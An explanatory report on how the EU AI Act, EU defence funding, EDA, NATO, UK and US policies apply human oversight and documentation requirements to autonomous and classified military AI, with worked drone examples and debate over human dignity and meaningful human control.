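# Human Oversight and Documentation Requirements for Autonomous and Classified Defence AI

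## What the requirements ask and which defence systems they reach

Human oversight and documentation requirements for defence AI are the laws, funding conditions and military policies that oblige armed forces and their suppliers to keep people in control of AI systems and to record how those systems work. Most derive from civilian principles for trustworthy AI. Under these principles, AI should be human-centric, meaning that it serves people and respects their rights and dignity. It should also be subject to human oversight, meaning that assigned people can understand, monitor, override and stop it. Its maker should keep technical documentation of its purpose, design, data, tests, limits and changes so that others can check the system. Armed forces use AI to steer drones, sort surveillance imagery, propose targets and, in some weapons, select and strike targets without a further command.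 No single law covers all these uses. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, the fullest civilian statute, excludes military systems, and defence ministries and their suppliers face the same demands through other laws, funding conditions and military policies.

### A drone that recognises targets

A small attack drone shows what the demands would mean in practice. Suppose it has a camera and an onboard image-recognition model, which the manufacturer trained on pictures of military vehicles. An operator marks a search area along a road and launches the drone. It flies there, the model labels one shape as an armoured vehicle with 87 per cent confidence, and the drone dives on it.

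The operator's role comes after the drone labels a target and before it dives, and an army can arrange that role in several ways. If the drone sends back the picture and waits for approval of each strike, the operator is in the loop. If it attacks unless the operator presses an abort key, the operator is on the loop. When jamming cuts the radio link, the operator can neither approve nor abort a strike, and if the drone attacks anyway, the operator is out of the loop.

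An autonomous weapon system is one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The drone is therefore autonomous even while somebody watches it, ready to abort. A decision-support system only proposes a target or a course of action, which a person then approves or rejects. If the same recognition model ran on a laptop at headquarters, marking vehicles on video for an analyst, it would be decision support. A changed setting can therefore move a product from one category to the other. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025) states that humans still make most decisions in current operations. It lists Israel's Iron Dome missile defence and the close-range defences of ships as exceptions, and predicts that autonomy will increase.

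Much of the drone's file would be classified. Governments grade information by the harm its disclosure could do. The EU has four levels, from Restricted, where disclosure would be disadvantageous, through Confidential and Secret to Top Secret, where it would do exceptionally grave damage. NATO has four parallel levels, while the United States has three (Confidential, Secret, Top Secret), as does the United Kingdom (Official, Secret, Top Secret). Someone cleared for a level may read a document at that level only if they have a task that requires the information, a condition known as "need to know". The drone's brochure may be public while the list of vehicles its model confuses with one another is Secret, so different parts of one file can have different readers.

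### What the AI Act requires of a high-risk system

In *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, Smuha (2025) describes the AI Act as essentially product-safety legislation, which requires makers to ensure that their AI systems are safe and sets stricter requirements as the risk increases. The heaviest requirements apply to high-risk systems. Some of these systems are parts of products that other EU law already regulates, such as medical devices, while others serve sensitive purposes listed in Annex III, including recruitment, policing and border control. Most duties fall on the provider, which develops a system and supplies it under its own name, and some fall on the deployer, which uses it. For the drone, these would be the manufacturer and the army. The Act binds neither of them, as explained below, but its articles show what full compliance would require.

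Article 1 includes human-centricity among the purposes of the Act. Recital 6 describes AI as a tool for people that should ultimately increase human well-being. Recitals are the explanatory statements at the start of an EU law, and they guide interpretation but create no duties. No article makes human-centricity a separate test for products, and it applies to manufacturers only through more concrete duties such as oversight and documentation.

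Oversight has its own article, and the European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the current wording. The provider must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, and must hand it over in a state that gives the overseers five abilities:

- They can understand the system's capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies. The drone's operator would have to know, for instance, that the model does badly on vehicles under camouflage nets.
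- They can remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The risk is obvious when the screen already shows a box around the target.
- They can interpret the output correctly, which for the drone includes knowing what a confidence of 87 per cent does and does not mean.
- They can decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output.
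- They can intervene or interrupt it through a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

The stop button requirement is easier to apply to a factory robot than to an aircraft. A drone in a dive has no obvious safe state, and the manufacturer would have to decide whether an aborted drone circles, lands or crashes into an empty field. The legislators left some room for such cases. Oversight must be commensurate with the risks, the autonomy and the context of use, the provider must build measures into the system "when technically feasible", and the overseers need the five abilities "as appropriate and proportionate". But the opening duty, to ensure effective oversight during the period of use, is not qualified in this way. On a plain reading, a drone that keeps fighting after losing its link would fail it.

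Article 11 obliges the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on sale, keep it up to date, and write it so that authorities can check compliance from it. The European Commission's *Annex IV* page lists nine items as the minimum content. The first is a general description of the system, including its intended purpose, version, hardware, user interface and instructions. The longest item covers development, including the design choices and their rationale, what the system optimises for, where the training data came from, who labelled them and how, the oversight measures, any changes planned in advance, cybersecurity, and test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons. The provider must also set out the system's capabilities and limits, its accuracy and its foreseeable unintended outcomes, and explain why the chosen performance metrics are appropriate. The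 remaining items are the risk-management system, the changes made over the lifecycle, the technical standards applied, the formal declaration of conformity and a plan for monitoring performance after sale.

A complete file on the drone would let an engineer who had never seen it find out how many pictures of civilian lorries the training set contained, how often the model mistook a lorry for an armoured vehicle, and which software version flew on a given day, all of which an adversary would also want to know.

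Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically in logs over its lifetime, so that people can later identify risky situations or substantial modifications, follow its performance after sale and monitor its operation. Other articles require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months. Useful entries for the drone would be the model version, each detection with its score, the state of the radio link and every command from the operator. If a drone destroys itself on impact, its log is lost unless it has already transmitted the entries.

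Most of the high-risk regime was due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators cited delays in technical standards and in setting up national supervisory structures. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), the Commission had wanted to tie the start to the availability of standards and guidance, but Parliament and Council settled on fixed dates. The Omnibus also simplifies documentation duties for small and mid-sized firms, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) page. As of December 2026, Articles 11, 12 and 14 do not yet apply to anyone, even civilian firms.

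### The word "exclusively"

The drone would stay outside the Act after those dates too. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the statute, shows the current Article 2(3). The Act does not apply to AI systems "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by a ministry or a private company.

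The exclusion grew during the negotiations. The Commission's original proposal exempted only systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* (2022), by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil-society group, quotes this wording and proposes an amendment to clarify it. The present text adds defence and national security and the phrase "with or without modification". Negotiators settled it in the final stages, according to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers.

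In the final version, "exclusively" describes the purpose for which someone supplies or uses the system, whatever engineers designed it for. The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* page, which reproduces the official explanatory text, shows how this applies to dual-use products, those with both civilian and military uses. If an army buys a civilian image-recognition product and flies it on a drone, with or without modifying it, the army's use falls outside the Act. If a company markets one product for both military and civilian purposes, the Act covers the product and the company must make it comply, though the army remains free to use it. If anyone uses a military system for civilian, humanitarian, law-enforcement or public-security purposes, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use, and the body using the system should ensure compliance.

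The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* page describes the exempt systems as those "exclusively designed" for military, defence or national security purposes. Read literally, that would bring the army's off-the-shelf product back under the Act, because it was not designed only for those purposes. The article and the recital both indicate that the product is exempt, and they prevail over a web page. A supplier who relied on the page could wrongly conclude that its system is covered by the Act, or that it is exempt.

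Context also determines which rules apply to less warlike products. In *Regulatory Mapping and Related Analysis*, Bružė, Sabaliauskaitė and colleagues examined a Lithuanian project for a device that detects attempts to photograph a confidential screen. They concluded that the device's legal classification depends heavily on where its owner installs it, because civilian offices, police stations and military headquarters are subject to different rules.

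### One product, two customers

An example shows when the duties start. In 2026 a company sells software to an army for guarding bases. The software finds people in video from towers and drones. Because the sale is exclusively military, the company has no duties under the Act and does not need an Annex IV file, logs or an oversight design. Later the border police want the same software to spot people approaching a land border and send out patrols.

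That new purpose is high-risk. The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* page gives almost the same example, in which surveillance towers, satellite imagery services or unmanned platforms flag human presence to trigger a border-control response. The same sensors would not be high-risk if their alerts went only to rescue coordinators looking for people in distress at sea.

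| Event | Position under the Act | Start of the high-risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| The company sells to the army alone | Outside | Never |
| The company sells to the border police before 2 December 2027 | Inside; the company is the provider | On a significant design change from that date, and by 2 August 2030 in any case |
| The company sells to the border police on or after 2 December 2027 | Inside; the company is the provider | Before the sale |
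| The army lends its copy to the border police in 2028 | Inside for that use; the police must ensure compliance | Before the police use it |
| The army goes on using its own copy | Outside | Never |

The 2030 date comes from a transitional rule for high-risk systems that are meant for public authorities and were already on the market or in service when the duties began. A supplier that sold the software to the army in 2026 seems to have a weak case for claiming this extra time on a police sale in 2028, because the army's copy was never a high-risk system in the Act's sense. The Act's prohibitions have mostly applied since February 2025, and they bind the police from the first day of use, whatever the date of the sale.

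A body that gives an existing system a new, high-risk purpose becomes its provider. Under the rules on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, the original supplier must then hand over sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for tests. The Omnibus spelled out these duties and made breaches punishable by fines. However, the supplier is exempt if it has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. A defence contractor could put that condition in every contract, and border police who took over the software anyway would have to reconstruct its training history without help from the people who know it. It is also unsettled how far Article 25 applies to a supplier whose only earlier sale fell outside the Act. If the software came with classified training data, the police would face a further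 obstacle, although the Act has special rules for sensitive files.

### The dispute over the exclusion

The official case for excluding defence is about who has authority. Recital 24 cites Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state, and the separate treaty chapter on common defence policy. It adds that public international law is the more appropriate framework for the use of lethal force. Another argument is practical, that exempt bodies often have their own rules. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation* (Constantino and van der Linden, 2025) gives the example of the Dutch intelligence service AIVD, whose governing statute already requires accurate data, trustworthy algorithms and a human component. Emanuele Gambula of the legal research group Lexify similarly says of weapons that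 procurement, certification and operational standards already bind defence suppliers in practice (Besliu, 2026, *Europe’s AI Act Leaves a Gap for Military AI Entering Civilian Life*).

Critics dispute the legal premise. In a 2020 case about telecommunications companies that stored customers' data for security purposes, the EU's Court of Justice held that a national security purpose does not by itself make EU law inapplicable. Constantino and van der Linden infer that the treaties did not require the legislators to exempt national security or defence. *The AI Act National Security Exception*, from the Institute for Information Law (IViR) in Amsterdam, goes further and argues that the exception contravenes earlier case law. The ruling supports the critics most strongly where a private firm supplies data or software to a security service, and less directly where an army's weapons are concerned.

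Their practical objection is harder to answer. Aljosa Ajanovic of the digital rights group EDRi told Besliu that checking a system when it enters civilian use is too late, because regulators can no longer fully examine how engineers gathered the data and trained the model. Frank Slijper of the Dutch peace organisation PAX added that systems developed on classified or operationally biased data may never meet civilian standards. The border-police case supports this objection, because the police need a file in 2028 that nobody was required to write in 2026. Gambula's answer relies on shared frameworks such as EDSTAR, a European reference system for defence standards. But EDSTAR serves technical interoperability, and each state decides whether to adopt such frameworks.

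International humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict, does not fill this gap in the same detail. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions obliges states to check the legality of new weapons, but it does not require a technical file, logs or a stop function. Constantino and van der Linden point out that enforcement comes years after a violation, if at all. The argument about legal authority explains why the EU does not impose Annex IV on armies, but it does not rule out a defence ministry wanting a similar file for its own purposes. Several institutions have begun to require or recommend parts of one.

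### How the demands reach defence all the same

Oversight requirements reach defence systems most directly through funding. The European Defence Fund, which the EU set up in 2021 with just under €8 billion for seven years, pays for joint military research and development. Under its founding regulation, it cannot fund lethal autonomous weapons that lack the possibility of meaningful human control over decisions to select and engage targets in strikes against humans. Applicants also submit an ethics self-assessment, which the Commission screens. A consortium seeking EU money for the drone would therefore have to show how a person could control its strikes, even though the AI Act does not apply.

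The condition covers only strikes against humans, so it does not affect drones that target only other drones. The regulation also expressly permits funding for early-warning systems and defensive countermeasures. The condition requires the "possibility" of meaningful human control, a term the regulation does not define, which is less than requiring actual control in every engagement. The condition also weakens once funding ends. Besliu describes two Fund projects that develop military AI, FaRADAI (€18 million) and EU-GUARDIAN (€13.5 million), and reports that no single EU institution has authority to track what becomes of such systems after a project ends. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that the Fund supports only research and development.

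The requirements can also reach defence systems through guidance. The European Defence Agency, through which member states cooperate on military capabilities, published its white paper on trustworthy AI in May 2025. Volunteers from industry, universities and some defence ministries wrote it, and it does not bind any state. Of its sixteen named authors, seven work for Airbus, Indra, MBDA or Thales and three for defence ministries, so it largely reflects what defence suppliers consider workable.

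The European Defence Agency white paper keeps much of the civilian scheme. It adopts the AI Act's definition of an AI system and recommends the EU's civilian ethics guidelines as a reference. It states that AI should augment human decisions, not replace them, and that each defence system should have a designated party accountable for its actions. The properties to measure include explainability, traceability, transparency and controllability, and the entry for controllability explicitly mentions meaningful human control.

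The first proposed change would widen the definition to include military doctrine, operational concepts and the presence of an adversary. Risk would include mission failure as well as harm to safety. The Act leaves most duties with the provider, but military customers usually take over risk and ownership formally from the supplier, because the use of force is a prerogative of the state. The paper also defines controllability as the ability of a human "or another external agent" to intervene, whereas Article 14 refers only to natural persons. Under the paper's definition, a second machine that shuts down the drone would count as control, which could matter a great deal for weapons that operate where no person can intervene.

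The white paper proposes a documentation procedure within procurement. Buyer and supplier assess the technical risks before the critical design review, when a programme fixes its detailed design. They tie each risk to measurable properties and test during acceptance whether the countermeasures worked. The stakeholders then decide whether to accept the remaining risk. This would produce many of the items in Annex IV, such as metrics, test results and known limits. The white paper is less definite about how to reconcile military secrecy with transparency. It says only that protocols should be developed to protect sensitive information while still allowing accountability. It is also inconsistent about the Act, which it describes in one passage as not mandatory for military applications and a page later lists among the reasons why defence organisations must adopt strict data governance.

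NATO's requirements are shorter and carry political weight. The alliance adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021 and reaffirmed them in 2024: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. The European Defence Agency summarises them as a baseline for allies that applies throughout a system's life and does not override existing national or international obligations. Governability comes closest to Article 14. It requires appropriate interaction between human and machine, and the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Traceability serves some of the same purposes as Articles 11 and 12. A Data and AI Review Board develops toolkits to help allies apply the principles, but the principles have no equivalent to the nine items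 of Annex IV, so an ally could follow them with extensive documentation or very little. The United States, the largest ally, also has its own directive on autonomy in weapons, 3000.09.

The United Kingdom has turned its principles into internal orders through Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, dated November 2024. Its first part is a directive, which the Ministry of Defence's own organisations must follow. Each organisation appoints a senior officer responsible for AI. Project teams assess a system's ethical risks, record the results and send the riskiest cases to higher levels for approval. A British drone programme would thus face duties similar to parts of the AI Act, but the ministry checks its own compliance.

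The publication implements five principles that the ministry adopted in 2022: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. Human-centricity requires teams to assess a system's good and bad effects on people over its whole life. For the drone, those people include its operator, the troops it protects, anyone living beside the road and the crew of the vehicle.

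## Human-centricity in systems built for use against people

The EU's texts on human-centric AI could refer to humans in general because hardly any civilian product exists to injure people. An attack drone, however, helps its operator by harming someone else. Before a ministry can call the drone human-centric, it has to decide what the term requires and whether it covers the crew of the target vehicle.

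### Three meanings of the word

Recital 7 of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) refers to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an independent expert group wrote. Under the guidelines, AI should empower people to make informed decisions and foster their fundamental rights. *The Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in FCAS*, by Azzano, Boria and colleagues, summarises the guidelines' four principles as respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. The principle of autonomy includes the idea that every human being has intrinsic worth, which neither other people nor new technologies should diminish. Recital 6 of the Act links the human-centric aim of Article 1 to the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights.

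These texts combine three demands that usually coincide in civilian products and come apart in weapons.

Human-centricity can mean designing a system to suit the people who use it or work beside it. For example, the European Defence Agency white paper says that the interface should always show who has control, and that designers should model what happens when the operator is tired or bored or the link fails. The paper even interprets human dignity this way, as a requirement that AI should augment human decisions.

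Human-centricity also requires protecting the people whom the system affects. This protection fully covers friendly troops and civilians. It covers enemy fighters once they surrender or are too badly wounded to fight, but until then the law of armed conflict allows an army to attack them. The civilian guidelines make no exception for enemy fighters. Under their principle of preventing harm, AI should neither cause harm nor otherwise adversely affect human beings, so a weapon that works as intended would breach the principle.

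The requirement to respect dignity applies to everyone, even an enemy fighter who is shooting, because it rests on a worth that people have simply as human beings.

Defence institutions differ on whether human-centricity extends to enemy fighters. The European Defence Agency paper calls for technology that supports operators, members of the defence forces and civilians, without mentioning the enemy. Its list of stakeholders includes "opponent" subjects, but defines them as designers of hostile AI, which leaves out an infantryman chased by a drone. The same paper recommends an advocate for people who cannot take part in the design process. A weapons programme could appoint one for the people its weapons will be used against, though the paper does not suggest this.

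The British principle of human-centricity extends to the people a system is used against. *The UK's AI Principles*, part of a discussion tool for military project teams, says the people who deserve respect may be "MOD personnel, civilians, or targets of military action". It says teams should prioritise human well-being but understand it in the context of military necessity. *Principles into Practice*, from the same tool, explains that necessity limits force rather than licensing it, since British doctrine treats unnecessary force as unlawful. Respect for targets therefore does not rule out killing them when it serves a military purpose, only when it serves none. In December 2025, officials told an advisory panel that a refresh of AI policy would be an opportunity to reaffirm the ministry's ethical principles, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025).

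### A gun, a recommendation tool and a drone

The same product can do well on one demand and badly on another, as three typical systems show.

| System | Suits the operator | Protects people affected | Respects dignity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile-defence gun on a ship | If the crew can see at once whether it is in automatic mode | Shields everyone aboard; endangers any aircraft it mistakes for a missile | Hardly at issue while the targets are missiles |
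| Target-recommendation tool | Analysts get a ranked list instead of hours of video | Depends on the error rate and on how many extra strikes it makes possible | If a person really considers each target |
| Anti-personnel drone that attacks on its own | Soldiers can strike from cover | Bystanders and surrendering fighters depend on the recognition model | No person considers the individual |

The gun is arguably the most human-centric of the three, even though it may fire without anyone's approval, because it destroys objects and saves the people behind it. Autonomy alone is therefore a poor measure of human-centricity. The drone could score highest for protecting its operator and lowest for dignity.

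The recommendation tool is harder to judge. Suppose analysts used to approve 10 targets a day and got one in ten wrong, and with the tool they approve 100 and get one in twenty wrong. The error rate has halved, but mistaken strikes have risen from one a day to five. The manufacturer can truthfully advertise greater accuracy even though people in the area are less safe.

### The argument from dignity

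Many opponents of autonomous weapons object to machines that choose people as targets even if the machines make no mistakes. Their argument has five premises:

1. Every person has a worth that no conduct forfeits, so enemy fighters have it too.
2. Respect for that worth requires whoever decides to kill a person to recognise the target as a person and weigh the reasons against killing.
3. A machine can do neither, because it only compares sensor data with a target profile.
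4. When an autonomous weapon selects and attacks someone, the machine makes the decision.
5. No gain in accuracy can make up for the missing recognition.

The first four premises imply that the attack violates the target's dignity, and the fifth adds that this holds "however accurate the weapon is". On this argument, a drone that hit only lawful targets would still wrong every one of them, so engineers could not answer the objection with a better model, as they can with complaints about misidentification.

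A common reply is that careless humans wrong the people they kill just as much as autonomous weapons do. An artillery crew that shells a map square knows nothing about the people in it, and a bored pilot may release a bomb without thinking about anyone below. The reply is an objection to premise 2, the requirement of individual recognition. If dignity does require such recognition, much lawful warfare also violates dignity, and autonomous weapons are not special. Otherwise, a machine's inability to recognise people as individuals does not violate their dignity.

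Defenders can fall back on a weaker version of premise 2, which requires only that the decider be able to recognise a person, even if he fails to. A gunner can hesitate, so a court can blame him if he does not. This still distinguishes the gunner from the machine, but by who can answer for the death, and the victim may have suffered exactly the same thing. Torregrosa Basco (2026), in *Emerging Technologies and the Laws of War*, a report for the European army commanders' organisation Finabel, takes this route, arguing that people must remain the ultimate decision-makers over life and death so that accountability does not disappear. The weaker version seems more defensible, since few states would accept a principle that also condemned artillery.

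Another reply is that machines may tell fighters from civilians better than frightened or exhausted soldiers do. Someone making this reply can accept premises 1 to 4 and dispute only premise 5, that accuracy cannot compensate. The bystanders whom a more accurate weapon would spare also have dignity, and treating premise 5 as absolute means accepting their deaths. If it is instead a weighty consideration, its defenders must say how many lives would outweigh it. The reply still depends on whether machines are in fact more accurate. Torregrosa Basco points to situations that AI can misread for lack of context, such as a civilian holding a weapon or a fighter trying to surrender. A high score on pictures of uniformed soldiers would be little evidence that a system can handle such cases.

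Premise 4 can also be disputed. An officer who sends a drone over one trench for ten minutes has arguably decided to kill whoever is in it, and the drone carries out that decision. This description fits poorly if the drone patrols a town for a week. Whether the officer or the drone decides therefore depends on how much the officer settles beforehand, and standards of human control try to specify how much that should be.

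### The law of armed conflict as a substitute

Armed forces can avoid the dispute by adopting a legal test, under which a system is acceptable if they can use it in compliance with the law of armed conflict. Recital 24 of the AI Act similarly defers to public international law. The test depends mainly on three rules. Distinction requires attackers to aim only at fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. Precautions require attackers to do everything feasible to check the target and limit harm to civilians.

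The legal test is demanding. Queen Mary University of London's *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity* argues that distinction and precautions require human judgement of context, intent and likely outcomes, which is difficult in systems that prioritise speed and scale. The test also includes proportionality, which civilian ethics lacks. The European Defence Agency paper criticises the usual lists of AI values for omitting it, along with effectiveness and self-protection.

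But the test permits things that fundamental rights would forbid. Suppose the anti-personnel drone finds an enemy soldier asleep in a trench, a kilometre from the nearest civilian. An attack can satisfy all three rules, because his status as a soldier makes him a lawful target even while he sleeps. Police officers could not shoot a sleeping suspect, because the right to life in its peacetime form allows them to use lethal force only when absolutely necessary, for example to stop an attack on someone. Writers on military AI sometimes mix up the two standards. Torregrosa Basco describes necessity as the use of minimal force and proportionality as a response that matches the threat, which is closer to the police standard than to the rules for attacking enemy soldiers.

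Civilians also have weaker claims under the substitute. It permits attacks that are expected to kill civilians if the number of deaths is not excessive, and it gives an injured bystander little individual recourse, whereas the AI Act lets people complain to national authorities about a high-risk system. A recommendation tool may also hold years of phone and location records about a whole population, most of whom will never be attacked. Privacy and non-discrimination rights are relevant to collecting such data, but the substitute's rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions mainly concern attacks.

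The law of armed conflict protects parts of human dignity by requiring humane treatment of prisoners and banning weapons that cause needless suffering. None of its rules expressly requires a human to make the decision to kill, and states disagree about whether the existing rules imply such a requirement.

Fundamental rights do not automatically lapse in wartime. According to Torregrosa Basco, the UN General Assembly affirmed in late 2024 that human rights law and humanitarian law both apply throughout the life cycle of military AI, although its resolution does not bind states. However, the European Convention on Human Rights allows states to suspend the right to life for deaths from lawful acts of war. In an armed conflict, fundamental rights therefore add the most protection for civilians and their data, and the least for combatants, such as a sleeping soldier.

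### A civilian checklist for a combat aircraft

Azzano and colleagues, nine engineers at Airbus Defence and Space, applied civilian criteria to a weapon system, the Future Combat Air System (FCAS). France, Germany and Spain set out to develop FCAS, which would connect a new fighter aircraft with drones and a shared data network. The engineers wrote their assessment for the FCAS Forum, a discussion group that Airbus runs with the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE. Its participants include ministries, academics, campaign groups and the church.

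The engineers used the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), a voluntary self-assessment that the EU's expert group published in July 2020. It turns the seven requirements of the 2019 guidelines into questions. In the presentation *The Responsible Use of AI in FCAS*, Carron (2021), one of the nine engineers, counts 131 questions in seven chapters, but the paper gives that number for the initial 2019 list.

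The engineers identified eight uses of AI in the aircraft system. They considered cyber security, operator training and cost reduction relatively uncritical. The others were mission planning, target detection and identification, situational awareness, flight guidance, and threat assessment with weapon aiming. They declined to sort the eight into acceptable and unacceptable uses because the functions depend on one another. For example, a detection model that labels vehicles becomes part of an attack once the aiming function uses its labels.

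The engineers then tested one use, target detection and identification, against two chapters, transparency and accountability. They left the chapter on human agency and oversight for later, along with those on robustness, privacy, non-discrimination and societal well-being. About 90 per cent of the questions tested were "totally applicable", which shows only that they made sense for the system, not whether it would pass. The published short version does not identify the questions that fitted less well. Its executive summary reports "full applicability" of ALTAI, a much broader claim than a test of two chapters and one use supports. Carron is more cautious in the slides, writing that the team "partially applied" the list and still had to investigate extensions for the military domain.

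The sample questions on those slides show why a good fit proves little about the people under attack. They include whether the maker checks that users understand the system's decisions and tells them about its limitations, and whether independent third parties can audit the system. In a combat aircraft the users are the crew, so good answers to the questions about users would show that the design suits them. The people in the targeting image would benefit only indirectly.

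The FCAS Forum's *FCAS AG Technical Responsibility, Minutes of the Meeting* (2021) record one comment that ALTAI is so generic that it applies to Facebook as much as to autonomous driving, and that no ethical design for an aircraft can follow from it. Participants wanted detailed scenarios, with pilots involved. In one sketch, an AI searched for a Russian-made air-defence system mounted on a heavy four-axle truck, which it might confuse with a construction vehicle of similar build. The AI would sort the candidates and the human would resolve the ambiguous ones. The sketch allowed 30 seconds for this, but 3 to 5 seconds was considered realistic in the discussion. Protecting construction workers would therefore depend on how much time and information the design gave the pilot.

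Airbus later commissioned a demonstrator of explainable AI. According to Fraunhofer FKIE's *How to implement ethical and legal principles for AI in defence*, the demonstrator involves former fighter pilots and should lay the foundations for certification and ethical approval. There was still no checklist for defence in 2025, when the European Defence Agency paper called for one. The paper praised the FCAS work but noted that self-assessment does not tell a team how to raise a score from 2 out of 5 to 4. Airbus' marketing page *Why we need AI within Defence* already advertises the company's defence AI as aligned with ALTAI. A buyer would need to ask which uses Airbus has assessed and whether it has completed the chapter on human oversight.

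## What counts as sufficient human control over a weapon

The states in the United Nations weapons talks agreed in September 2026 that complying with the law of war requires human control and judgement, but they did not agree on how much. An officer can approve every strike, or can set the type of target, the area and the time limit before launch and leave the rest to the weapon. Governments disagree on whether limits set in advance are enough. They use three competing phrases in this debate, and the United States has built detailed rules around one of them.

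### Control, judgment or involvement

Campaign groups such as Stop Killer Robots and Human Rights Watch demand "meaningful human control", as do many of the states that want a treaty. The phrase also appears in the European Defence Fund's funding condition. It has no agreed definition, and scholars locate the control at different points. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main accounts. Roff and Moyes require deliberate human judgement over each engagement. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require that a weapon respond to the relevant human reasons and that a person who understood its capabilities be answerable for what it does. Ekelhof finds control in the whole targeting process, from planning onwards, rather than at the moment of firing.

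The U.S. Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Unlike control, judgment can end before launch. A commander may judge that a weapon suits a task and then be unable to recall it. The standard therefore excludes weapons that leave no room for human judgment, but it does not exclude any particular degree of autonomy. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, the US mission to the UN said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level of judgment depends on the environment in which the weapon operates.

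Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. This involvement can be live supervision or limits that people set in advance. The phrase does not specify what involvement is appropriate in which circumstances.

UN diplomats combined parts of all three in a December 2025 draft, which refers to "context-appropriate human judgement and control" (CCW GGE on LAWS, *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text status 18 December 2025*, 2025). Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records that the chair of the talks then asked whether this wording allowed people to exercise control indirectly, for instance before the system selects a target. In a United Nations transcript, Türkiye's delegate states that the references to control and judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant direct control of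 a weapon.

The phrases give different answers on whether the drone that searches a road for armoured vehicles may strike. Suppose its operator restricts it to ten kilometres of road and 40 minutes, and jamming cuts the link after five minutes. Under Roff and Moyes's account of meaningful control, the drone may not strike, because nobody has considered the particular vehicle. Under the American standard, it may strike if a commander judged those limits right for that road and testing gave good grounds for trusting the model. Under the British phrase, the answer depends on whether the limits amount to enough human involvement in that setting, so it could differ between a desert track and a commuter road.

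### What Directive 3000.09 defines and requires

The Pentagon issued the current directive in January 2023 to replace a version from 2012. It sorts weapons by what the operator still has to do:

- An autonomous weapon system needs nothing further from the operator once activated.
- An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system is an autonomous one whose design lets the operator step in and end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.
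- A semi-autonomous weapon system can engage only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

A semi-autonomous weapon roughly corresponds to a human in the loop, and an operator-supervised weapon to a human on the loop. Most new autonomous weapons need senior review before development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons do not, so a programme office in a hurry has a reason to prefer that label. Just Security adds that contractors tend to describe their products in whatever terms win the contract.

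Some of the directive's requirements are fairly concrete. The services must test weapons in realistic conditions, against opponents who adapt. A weapon must complete engagements within a time and area consistent with the commander's intentions, and if it cannot, it must break off or get further input from the operator. Its controls must show its status and give trained operators clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

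The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed platforms. It also does not apply to systems that are not weapons, which seems to exclude a target-recommendation tool at headquarters.

The policy does not require a person to approve each attack, though official statements suggest otherwise. In June 2026 a Pentagon official said that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not autonomously select or strike targets, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV. The official did not define a critical operational decision. The claim about autonomous targeting also seems to conflict with the directive, which exempts certain operator-supervised weapons from senior review because they defend bases and ships by selecting and engaging incoming attacks. Both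 can be true if the department does not count those defences as AI.

At best the official was describing current practice, which the Pentagon could change without amending the directive. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the United States does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and knows of no report to the contrary. That interpretation is generous, because the directive sets out a route to approval for such weapons and bans none of them.

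### Weapons that are hard to classify

Israel's Harpy drone has been able to find and destroy enemy radar transmitters since the early 1990s. No person selects the specific radar, so the Harpy arguably met the American definition of an autonomous weapon two decades before the Pentagon wrote it. The argument that humans still have sufficient control over it depends on the type of target. An air-defence radar is an object, not a person, and few civilian devices emit a similar signal. But the signal doesn't show who is near the antenna, so somebody has to assess the surroundings before launch, and that assessment is more likely to be out of date the longer the drone waits to strike.

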